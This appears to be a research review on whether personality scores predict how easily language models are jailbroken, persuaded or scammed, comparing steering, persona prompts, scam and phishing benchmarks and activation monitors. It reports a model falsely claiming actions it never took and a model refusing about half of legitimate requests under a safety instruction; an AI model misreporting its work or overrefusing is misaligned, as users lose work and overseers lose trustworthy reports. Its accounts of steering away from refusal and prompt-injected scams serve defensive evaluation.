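The conscientious, agreeable character, which mattered most, was also the worst matched. Its gap was 0.41, against 0.12 for the careless character and 0.13 for one that combined the dark traits. The paper gives only the size of each gap, so the steered character could have been more or less conscientious and agreeable than the prompted one. A mismatch of that size seems unlikely to explain a rise from 3.8 to 81.8 per cent, but the control does not rule out that it contributed.

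Li and colleagues ran a more convincing test, steering five characters at five strengths. At the weakest strength, the average unsafe rate was 11 per cent, below the rate under prompting, yet the ranking of the characters was still almost the reverse of the prompted one, with a correlation of −0.90. Overly strong steering therefore can't be the whole cause of the reversal.

Other models mostly did not show the reversal:

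| Model | Conscientious, agreeable character when prompted | Same character when steered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 81.8% | Clear reversal |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 6.3% | 60.0% | Clear reversal |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 7.5% | 23.5% | Partial reversal |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.3% | 11.5% | None |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 6.8% | 1.5% | None |

QwQ 32B showed no clear reversal either, averaging 9.3 per cent unsafe answers under steering. On Gemma, every steered character gave unsafe answers between 9.5 and 11.7 per cent of the time, so steering a trait made little difference. The DeepSeek figure comes from stronger steering, under which even the neutral condition reached 28.8 per cent. In a smaller check at the strength used for the other models, the conscientious, agreeable character still gave unsafe answers more often than the careless one (51 per cent compared with 34 per cent).

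### Why steering towards conscientiousness might weaken refusals

Li and colleagues offer a partial geometric explanation. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse also corresponds to a direction in its activations. If a trait's direction points partly away from refusal, steering towards the trait will make the model refuse less. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

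On Llama, the average cosine similarity with refusal was −0.16 for conscientiousness, −0.11 for agreeableness, −0.09 for openness, −0.03 for extraversion and 0.08 for neuroticism. These values are small, but their order fits the behaviour fairly well. Steering towards high rather than low conscientiousness raised the unsafe rate by 48 points, the largest increase for any trait, while doing the same for neuroticism lowered it by 54 points.

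The geometry does not explain why steering in the opposite direction also made unsafe answers more common. Steering towards low conscientiousness reverses the direction's sign, so it should have pushed Llama towards refusing, but the unsafe rate was 29.5 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for the neutral character in the same test. Steering of almost any kind seems to have weakened Llama's refusals, and the direction affected how much. The geometry also does not predict which models are vulnerable. On Qwen3.5 9B, all five cosines had the same signs as on Llama, but the average unsafe rate under steering was only 9.4 per cent.

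Steering also doesn't produce every trait equally well. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, rated how strongly each trait showed in a steered model's answers on a scale from 0 to 100. At their strongest setting, carelessness rose from 3 to 96, but self-interest, their version of low agreeableness, rose only from 8 to 21. They attribute the smaller rise to safety training. A model steered towards low agreeableness may therefore not become very disagreeable, in which case its rate of unsafe answers would be weak evidence about disagreeable characters.

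### How agreeable characters can be both more pliable and safer

Shah and colleagues found that more agreeable characters agreed with users' opinions more often in most of their models. In the experiments on harmful requests, agreeable characters were usually safer than disagreeable ones. These findings are compatible if agreeing with an opinion and helping with a harmful request come from different tendencies.

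Fitz and colleagues' appendix contains measures close to both for the same models. One test measured how often a model changed its answer to a factual question after the tester rejected it. In another, the model judged everyday moral situations. The table shows the percentages for both tests, with no assigned personality and with low agreeableness.

| Model | Changed its answer, no character | Changed its answer, low agreeableness | Moral questions right, no character | Moral questions right, low agreeableness |
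|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 71.4 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.2 | 6.4 | 67.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.7 | 58.1 | 63.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.5 | 23.9 | 64.9 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 13.2 | 71.5 | 39.5 |

All five models held on to their answers more firmly and made worse moral judgements when playing the disagreeable character. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on the moral questions, which have two possible answers, so scores of 38 to 45 per cent suggest that the models were choosing the answers a bad person would give.

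Part of the greater firmness came from having a personality description at all. A medium level of agreeableness also made all five models change their answers less often, although low agreeableness had a larger effect in four of them. The results table labels the measure "admits mistakes", so it may include cases where the first answer was wrong and the model was right to change it.

Agreeableness combines a willingness to go along with people and a concern for their welfare. The two rarely conflict over an opinion about school grades, but they do conflict over a request for help with a crime. The results for prompted characters suggest that concern for others usually outweighs the willingness to go along.

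Agreeableness does not always make harmful answers less likely. The disagreeable character on Gemma 3 gave in to repeated requests far less often than the plain model did, perhaps because an uncooperative character also refuses harmful requests. Steering Llama toward high agreeableness raised its unsafe rate to 72 per cent. In the printed examples, the steered conscientious and agreeable character complied thoroughly and helpfully, and Li and colleagues suggest that steering amplified helpfulness so that it overrode safety. The steering may have made the model more cooperative without adding much concern for others.

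Scoring the parts of agreeableness separately would test this account. If it is right, the cooperation items should predict agreement with opinions, and the morality and sympathy items should predict refusal of harmful requests. A single agreeableness score averages these items, so it can't measure how easily a character can be manipulated in general.

Low conscientiousness involved less of a trade-off, because it usually made models easier to sway as well as less safe. It raised the share of changed answers from 9.5 to 98.8 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 40.5 to 80.7 per cent in DeepSeek-V3. The share rose slightly in Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, and fell by 8 percentage points in Llama 3 8B.

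### Does the score add anything to the description?

Describing a character as careless or rude also implies that the character breaks rules. The model may be following that instruction, in which case the trait score would only repeat information already in the prompt. The wording of the prompts makes this plausible. Fitz and colleagues' low-agreeableness description includes "immoral" and "dishonest", so the character's failure on a test of morality is unsurprising. Xu and colleagues built their characters from phrases that closely follow the items of the Big Five Inventory, such as "tends to be lazy".

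The personality score itself does not seem to determine how a model behaves, since models with similar scores behaved very differently. Fitz and colleagues' low-conscientiousness prompt lowered conscientiousness scores to between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 5 in all five models, but the change in TruthfulQA scores ranged from a loss of 39 points to a gain of 1. (One table repeats Llama 3 70B's scores for Llama 4 Maverick, apparently by mistake, but the paper's effect sizes imply that Maverick's conscientiousness score was about 1.05.)

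GPT-4.1 scored about the same on conscientiousness with two different descriptions, 1.10 when the description mentioned only low conscientiousness and 1.17 when it also called the model disagreeable and extraverted. With the first description it scored 44 per cent on TruthfulQA and 68 per cent on general knowledge, and with the second it scored 74 and 84 per cent. A prompt that consists only of words such as "lazy" and "negligent" seems to work as an instruction to do the test badly, and other adjectives seem to weaken this effect.

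A high score on a trait associated with safety can also be misleading. When Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a separate questionnaire, it scored 47.7 for agreeableness as the extraverted character and 38.7 with no character, on a scale from 10 to 50. The extraverted character also scored slightly higher on conscientiousness. An auditor relying on those two traits would have expected it to be among the safest characters, but Xu and colleagues report that extraverted characters were less safe.

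Li and colleagues designed one pair of characters to test the effect of wording. Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate people, and narcissism had identical Big Five profiles in their study but different labels. When steered, the two had identical unsafe rates, as they should, because steering used only the profile. When prompted, they differed on every model:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
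|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 23.5% | 51.3% | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| Narcissism | 35.0% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 47.0% |

The average rate of harmful answers under prompting varied by less than 2 points between runs, so differences of around 10 points are probably real. The wording of the prompt therefore affects the rate in addition to the trait profile. But on every model, both characters gave harmful answers far more often than the neutral assistant, so the label explains only part of the increase.

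The rest of the prompt also affects how often a model gives unsafe answers. Li and colleagues tested adding five harmless exchanges after each description to show the character in everyday situations. The intended traits were the same, but the average unsafe rate fell from 31.6 to 2.8 per cent on Gemma and from 17.3 to 5.9 per cent on Llama. It fell by only 3 and 6 percentage points on the two Qwen models.

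Some results don't fit the simplest version of the instruction explanation. Being anxious does not imply breaking rules, yet the highly neurotic character gave unsafe answers 23 to 34 per cent of the time. A stranger case is a character that Li and colleagues call the Calm Authority, which is high in conscientiousness, high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism. Without the low neuroticism, the same combination is the conscientious, agreeable character that was so safe under prompting. Low neuroticism was fairly safe on its own too. Together they were not:

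| Prompted character | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Low neuroticism only | 5.9% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.2% | 43.5% |

No method that adds up trait scores would predict the result in the bottom row. The paper prints only five of its 25 prompts, not including the one for this row. The prompt's wording could explain the result if it mentions authority, but if it only lists words such as "organised", "kind" and "calm", neither the trait scores nor an implied instruction to break rules explains it.

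Experiments show that training, like an instruction in the prompt, can change how often a model gives harmful answers. When Merzouk and colleagues trained a model on personality statements, one sentence in the prompt allowed it to decline a statement, which might have taught it to refuse. They removed that sentence and concluded that it was not the source of the improvement. This does not show that a personality trait was responsible, because reversed answers also worked.

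A direct test would have people read each description and estimate how likely the character is to break rules. If those estimates correlate at a with the trait score and at b with the unsafe rate, and the score correlates at r with the unsafe rate, the link that remains once the estimates are taken into account is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose a low-conscientiousness score correlates at 0.60 with the unsafe rate and at 0.80 with the readers' estimates. If the estimates correlate at 0.75 with the unsafe rate, the correlation between the score and the unsafe rate falls to zero after controlling for the estimates, and the questionnaire adds nothing to reading the prompt. If the estimates correlate at only 0.50 with the unsafe rate, a correlation of 0.38 remains and the questionnaire is worth running. None of the three teams reports such a comparison. Until someone does, a developer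 choosing a character would learn more from sending harmful requests to a model given the exact prompt than from scoring the character on a questionnaire.

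## What predicts susceptibility better than a personality test?

A short test of the behaviour itself is the best predictor of susceptibility so far. Models differ widely in how often a tester can argue them out of a right answer or trick them into paying a stranger, so a buyer would learn more from a few dozen conversations than from a personality test. Researchers have also built tests that avoid some faults of personality tests, but they have rarely checked whether these predict how models behave under pressure.

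### Traits, false beliefs and tricked agents

No published study appears to have given a range of ordinary models a Big Five inventory and then measured how often someone could argue each one into a false belief, or trick it while it worked as an agent. The closest experiments assign traits to characters that models play. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes one in which Pratelli and Petrocchi gave agents Big Five traits and tested whether their susceptibility to misinformation varied with those traits as it does in people. The agents only partly reproduced the human differences.

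*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) simulates scam victims, each with a Big Five profile in its prompt. The designers expected an agreeable victim to be more trusting and a neurotic one more suspicious. These victims stand in for people, so a trusting one would show that the model can portray trust, not that the same model is easy to trick when it handles someone's email.

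*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports that characters assigned open, agreeable and extraverted traits were better at persuading others. This does not show how easily others could persuade them.

One experiment on false beliefs did include a trait-like instruction. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) told six models that they had low self-esteem. GPT-4o mini then kept 53 per cent of its answers under pressure, compared with 72 per cent without the instruction. The other five models changed by about 5 points or less, and some became more resistant. The researchers did not give the models a questionnaire, so even the GPT-4o mini result does not link a trait score to susceptibility.

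### Arguing a model out of its answer

The same experiment is a good example of a direct test. Huang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. GPT-4o wrote the arguments for the wrong answers. After each of four rounds of argument, the researchers asked the question again in a separate prompt that they kept out of the conversation, and read the answer from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This method detects models that reject an argument in words but switch when they have to choose. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model did not switch from right to wrong.

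| Model | General facts | Medicine | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The published formula divides by all the questions, including those the model got wrong at the start, so wrong first answers can make a model look resistant to manipulation. That could explain part of Mistral's surprisingly high figure for hate speech. It can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table, because Llama 3.2 3B can't have given more than a few wrong first answers.

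A direct test of susceptibility on one subject predicted susceptibility on another fairly well. The six models ranked in nearly the same order on general facts and on medicine, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The ranking on hate speech correlated at 0.71 with the ranking on general facts and at 0.83 with the ranking on medicine.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model accepted a false statement after reading one persuasive message. The study used 1,919 statements and compared 11 types of appeal with a message that followed no strategy. The figures for GPT-4o are averages of its results in four subject areas.

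| Model | No strategy | Least effective appeal | Most effective appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 7% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 13% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 34% | 55% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68% | 59% | 76% |

Each model in this table argued with a copy of itself, so Falcon's 68 per cent could mean that Falcon is easy to persuade, that it argues well, or both. Ju and colleagues also had every model argue with every other, which separates these two effects. GPT-4o was by far the hardest to persuade, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether Qwen or Falcon was easier to persuade.

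### Tricking an agent

Newer models still often fall for scams when they work as agents. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in a simulated world of more than 30 applications, including ones for payments, shopping and work. GPT-5.4 played the scammer and could reach the agent only by sending messages. A scam succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised transfer or gave away credentials. *SEA* ran 160 scams in Chinese and 160 in English, but tested GPT-6 only in Chinese.

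They also repeated the scams with prompt injection, in which the messages included commands aimed directly at the agent. The last column below gives the percentage of the scammer's checkable claims that the agent verified with its tools during the scams without prompt injection. All figures are for Chinese.

| Model | Scams that succeeded | With prompt injection | Claims verified |
|---|---|---|---|
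| GPT-6 | 16.9 | 42.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 68.8 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2 | 66.2 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5 | 48.8 | 11.5 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1 | 70.6 | 15.1 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8 | 56.2 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 75.6 | 76.9 | 6.7 |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4 | 85.6 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.3 | 86.2 | 9.9 |

Small gaps in the table, such as the difference of two scams out of 160 between GPT-6 and GPT-5.4, mean little. A low rate can also come partly from refusing requests in general, as it did for GPT-5.4, which refused 45 per cent of legitimate requests in a separate test. Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have done something, such as calling the police, without using the tool for it.

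The models ranked differently in English than in Chinese. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1 per cent in Chinese to 43.1 per cent in English, while the rate against Gemini 3.1 fell from 52.5 to 38.8 per cent, the lowest of the ten models tested in English. A company deploying an agent in English should therefore not choose it based on its results in Chinese.

Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested email assistants and found an even sharper divide. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, safely handled every phishing email taken from public collections. The researchers then had another model write new emails and revise its approach according to how each assistant responded. Qwen3.7 Plus's combined failure score rose from 0.12 out of 1 on unrevised synthetic emails to 0.95 on the revised ones, while the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini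 3.5 Flash hardly changed.

Nine more models received emails written with a general strategy based on the earlier results. Four of them recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45 per cent. The batches were small, with apparently about a dozen phishing emails in some comparisons, so one email could change a rate by 8 percentage points. The gap between the two groups of assistants is still far too large to be explained by sampling error.

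### What went with resistance

More capable models often resisted manipulation better, but capability did not reliably predict resistance. In the scam tests, Qwen3.6 Plus did only slightly better than the much smaller Qwen3 8B. Qwen 2.5 7B kept more of its answers than the 72B version, which is ten times larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that more extensive training to be agreeable may have weakened the larger model, though they did not test this.

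A model's confidence in its first answer is a more promising warning sign, and it is easy to measure. Huang and colleagues found that models gave up answers sooner when they had started with less confidence in them. Similarly, haliseker found that models switched most on moral dilemmas they had initially answered inconsistently. Both results concern which answers a model will drop, and they do not show that models with higher average confidence resist better.

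Asking a model how confident it is can lower its resistance. When Huang and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence along with each answer, resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Testers can avoid this by reading confidence from the model's probabilities, which adds nothing to the conversation.

Training and instructions greatly changed susceptibility in some models. Huang and colleagues trained each model on 400 examples in which it had previously given in. On questions of that kind, resistance rose from 60 to 99 per cent in GPT-4o mini and from 36 to 79 per cent in Mistral 7B, but stayed at about 13 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B. A system prompt telling the model to keep its correct answers worked almost as well as training for GPT-4o mini (95 per cent) and better for Llama (39 per cent). These figures do not show better judgement, since a model that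 never changed its answer would score 100 per cent.

He et al. also measured whether defences against scams made models refuse legitimate requests. Training Qwen3 8B on simulated scams lowered the scams' success rate from 84.3 to 38.8 per cent, and the model still completed 87.5 per cent of legitimate requests. A safety instruction cut GPT-5.4's rate from 18.1 to 0.6 per cent, but the model then refused 55 per cent of legitimate requests. Because susceptibility depends on the system prompt, a test of the bare model may not describe the product built on it.

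The type of appeal also mattered, and its effects sometimes differed from those seen in people. In all four models that Ju and colleagues tested, flattery made the false statements less persuasive than using no strategy. Tan and colleagues correlated the appeals in 180 emails with the results, using a measure for pairs of yes-or-no variables. Urgency was associated with fewer missed phishing emails (−0.20), while appeals to consistency with earlier commitments were associated with more (0.24). Obvious pressure may be easier for a model to recognise, perhaps because warnings about it are common in training data.

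Circumstances affected how easily agents were scammed, as they do for people. Scams succeeded much more often when the agent could not check a claim with the user's family or colleagues. But DeepSeek-V4, which verified claims more than any other model, still fell for three quarters of the scams.

### Questions about situations

Several research groups have tried to improve on inventories without testing manipulation directly. One approach is to narrow the question to the behaviour of interest, as the intention questions did with mixed success. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared instructions that described an agent's attitude to risk with instructions that described its Big Five traits. The narrower instructions moved a measure of risk-taking from 0.00 to 1.35, where 1 is neutral. The Big Five instructions moved it from 0.07 to 0.92 and also changed how the agents learned.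 The experiment did not involve manipulation, and among people even StP-II, a scale made for persuasion, predicted it only weakly.

In TRAIT, the test in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, models give advice about situations instead of describing themselves. GPT-4 expanded the 71 items of the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, then combined each description with five everyday situations from a large database to produce 8,000 questions. Every question has four options, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. In one question, a user who walks to clear their head finds that inviting friends has made the walks less peaceful. Advising the user to walk alone counts towards low extraversion, and advising them to keep the walks sociable counts towards high extraversion.

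TRAIT's format reduced some of the problems with inventories. Averaged over eight models, swapping the order of the options changed 34 per cent of answers on TRAIT, compared with 62 per cent on the BFI-44. When replying freely, models refused to answer 3 per cent of the questions on TRAIT and 54 per cent on the BFI-44. Rewording the questions, however, changed about a quarter of the answers on both tests.

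To check validity, the researchers told models to be high or low in a trait and checked whether the score moved in the right direction. It did in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent for the BFI-44. Two psychologists also agreed with the intended meaning of 97.5 per cent of the options in a sample of 200 questions. These checks show that the test can detect an instruction and that its options make sense. The paper does not base its case on any measure of behaviour under pressure, and nobody argues with the model after it gives its advice.

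In situational judgement tests, which employers use to select staff, respondents also choose what to do in a realistic scene. For *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 20 scenes from police work and a language model produced variations. Each scene offers six reasonable responses, one for each trait in HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to five traits much like the Big Five. The respondents were fictional police officers, simulated mainly by Gemma 3 4B.

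A simple count of choices would confuse a trait with the general popularity of an option. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that estimates the two separately. In its usual form, the probability that a respondent with trait scores θ chooses option k is

exp(aₖ·θ + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ·θ + cⱼ),

where aₖ describes which traits draw respondents to the option and cₖ describes how popular it is with everyone. If nearly all the officers choose to calm a quarrel, for example, cₖ is high and the choice reveals little about any one of them.

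Yost and colleagues report that the resulting scores predicted performance on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding. That is better evidence than agreement between two questionnaires. But neither test puts pressure on the model. The study also compared characters, so it does not show that the scores could rank ordinary models.

In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to hide the test's purpose altogether by adapting projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets a person's responses to something ambiguous. A model playing a character tells stories about 8 pictures, describes 10 inkblots and completes 20 sentences. All the material is new, so the model can't have memorised typical answers. A second model scores each response according to written rules. For example, in the inkblot test, accurate descriptions raise the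 score for clear thinking, unusual ones lower it, and badly distorted ones lower it three times as much. A model then uses the scores and explanations to estimate personality traits or mental health risks.

When the researchers encouraged the characters to give socially desirable answers, questionnaire scores shifted in a consistent direction, while GenPT responses showed little overall drift. Questionnaires were still slightly better at recovering personality traits from a plain character description. The researchers pressured the characters to look good on the test, which is different from pressuring them to believe something false or hand over a password. GenPT's final score also depends on how models interpret the stories, and psychologists still dispute the validity of projective tests for people.

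### Measuring activations

Internal measurements avoid questions entirely. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to sycophancy, malice and inventing facts. They found each direction much as Li and colleagues did for steering, by comparing the activations when they prompted the model to show the trait and to avoid it. If v is the resulting direction and a is the model's activations in a new conversation, the score is

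a·v / |v|,

which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. Unlike steering, this reads the activations without changing them.

A monitor can calculate this score before the model replies. Across different system prompts, the score correlated closely with how strongly the trait appeared in the reply. The correlation was weaker among conversations with similar prompts, so the score is better at detecting that someone has told a model to flatter users than at predicting which user will persuade it.

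*The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general measure. The researchers recorded activations while open-weight models played hundreds of characters, and found that the activations varied most along a direction running from the usual helpful assistant to characters unlike it. Emotional conversations and conversations about the model's own nature tended to move a model away from the assistant end. Limiting that movement reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a character.

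This is the only one of these alternatives that has been checked against a form of manipulation. It still would not help someone choose between models, because calculating the score requires access to the activations, which companies rarely give for hosted models. Activations also have different scales in different models, so a score of 2 in one model doesn't correspond to any fixed score in another. The measure suits a developer who wants to notice when a model is drifting during a conversation.

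### What a direct test costs

Most of the work in a direct test is writing it. He and colleagues needed about an hour for each scam, or eight working weeks for all 320, and they consulted fraud specialists. Having a model write the scams takes less work but makes the test much less revealing. The best model-written set succeeded against Qwen3 8B 31 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the human-written set.

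Testing a model in scam conversations takes roughly the same order of replies as a personality test. The conversations apparently stop after 40 turns, so 160 of them require at most 6,400 turns from the agent. Thirty repetitions of the BFI-44 take 1,320 replies, and a single pass through TRAIT takes 8,000. However, an agent's turn is longer than a single-digit questionnaire answer, and a second model has to play the scammer.

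A tester can also use far fewer conversations. The success rates for the 11 models in Chinese have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so guessing that a new model is average gives an expected error of roughly 24 points. Using a personality score that correlates with the success rate at r reduces that error to 24√(1 − r²) points. Estimating the rate from a random sample of n scams instead gives a standard error of at most 50/√n points.

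| What the tester knows about a new model | Typical error in its estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 points |
| A personality score with r = 0.20 | 24 points |
| A personality score with r = 0.60 | 19 points |
| The results of 10 scams | 16 points or less |
| The results of 50 scams | 7 points or less |

Ten conversations would therefore predict susceptibility better than even a personality score that correlated with it at 0.60, which is three times the usual maximum for a broad trait in people.

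A direct test of manipulation has less of an advantage over a personality test when the model later faces a different kind of pressure. In the table from He and colleagues, models' rates on scams with and without prompt injection have a rank correlation of 0.83 and an ordinary correlation of 0.65, although the paper concludes that resisting scams and resisting prompt injection are independent abilities because some models did well at one and badly at the other. Knowing how a model handled scams without injection would reduce the error in predicting its rate with injection from about 22 points to 16. The improvement would probably be smaller for a truly new kind of attack, since both versions used the same underlying scams.

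The phishing experiment shows that even a direct test can predict susceptibility very poorly. All six assistants scored perfectly on the public emails, so the test could not rank them, but four then failed often on the adapted emails. The public collections date largely from the 2000s, so the models may have seen them in training, as they have the standard personality inventories.

How easily an agent is persuaded may also fail to predict what it does later. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with agents, mainly GPT-4.1 nano with different personas, about controversial opinions and then gave them unrelated work. The agents took 56 per cent longer to do web research after persuasion than after a neutral conversation, but only 15 per cent longer than after no added conversation. The personas and types of argument that produced the most lasting changes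 of opinion did not reliably produce the largest changes in the work. This is weak evidence about manipulation, because longer research is not harmful in itself, but it is a reason to test the action that matters instead of an opinion.

A developer who relies on direct tests would regularly need new test material, in the language and with the system prompt that customers will use. Writing fifty new scams at an hour each would take a little over a week of work, and the same set could then test every model under consideration.
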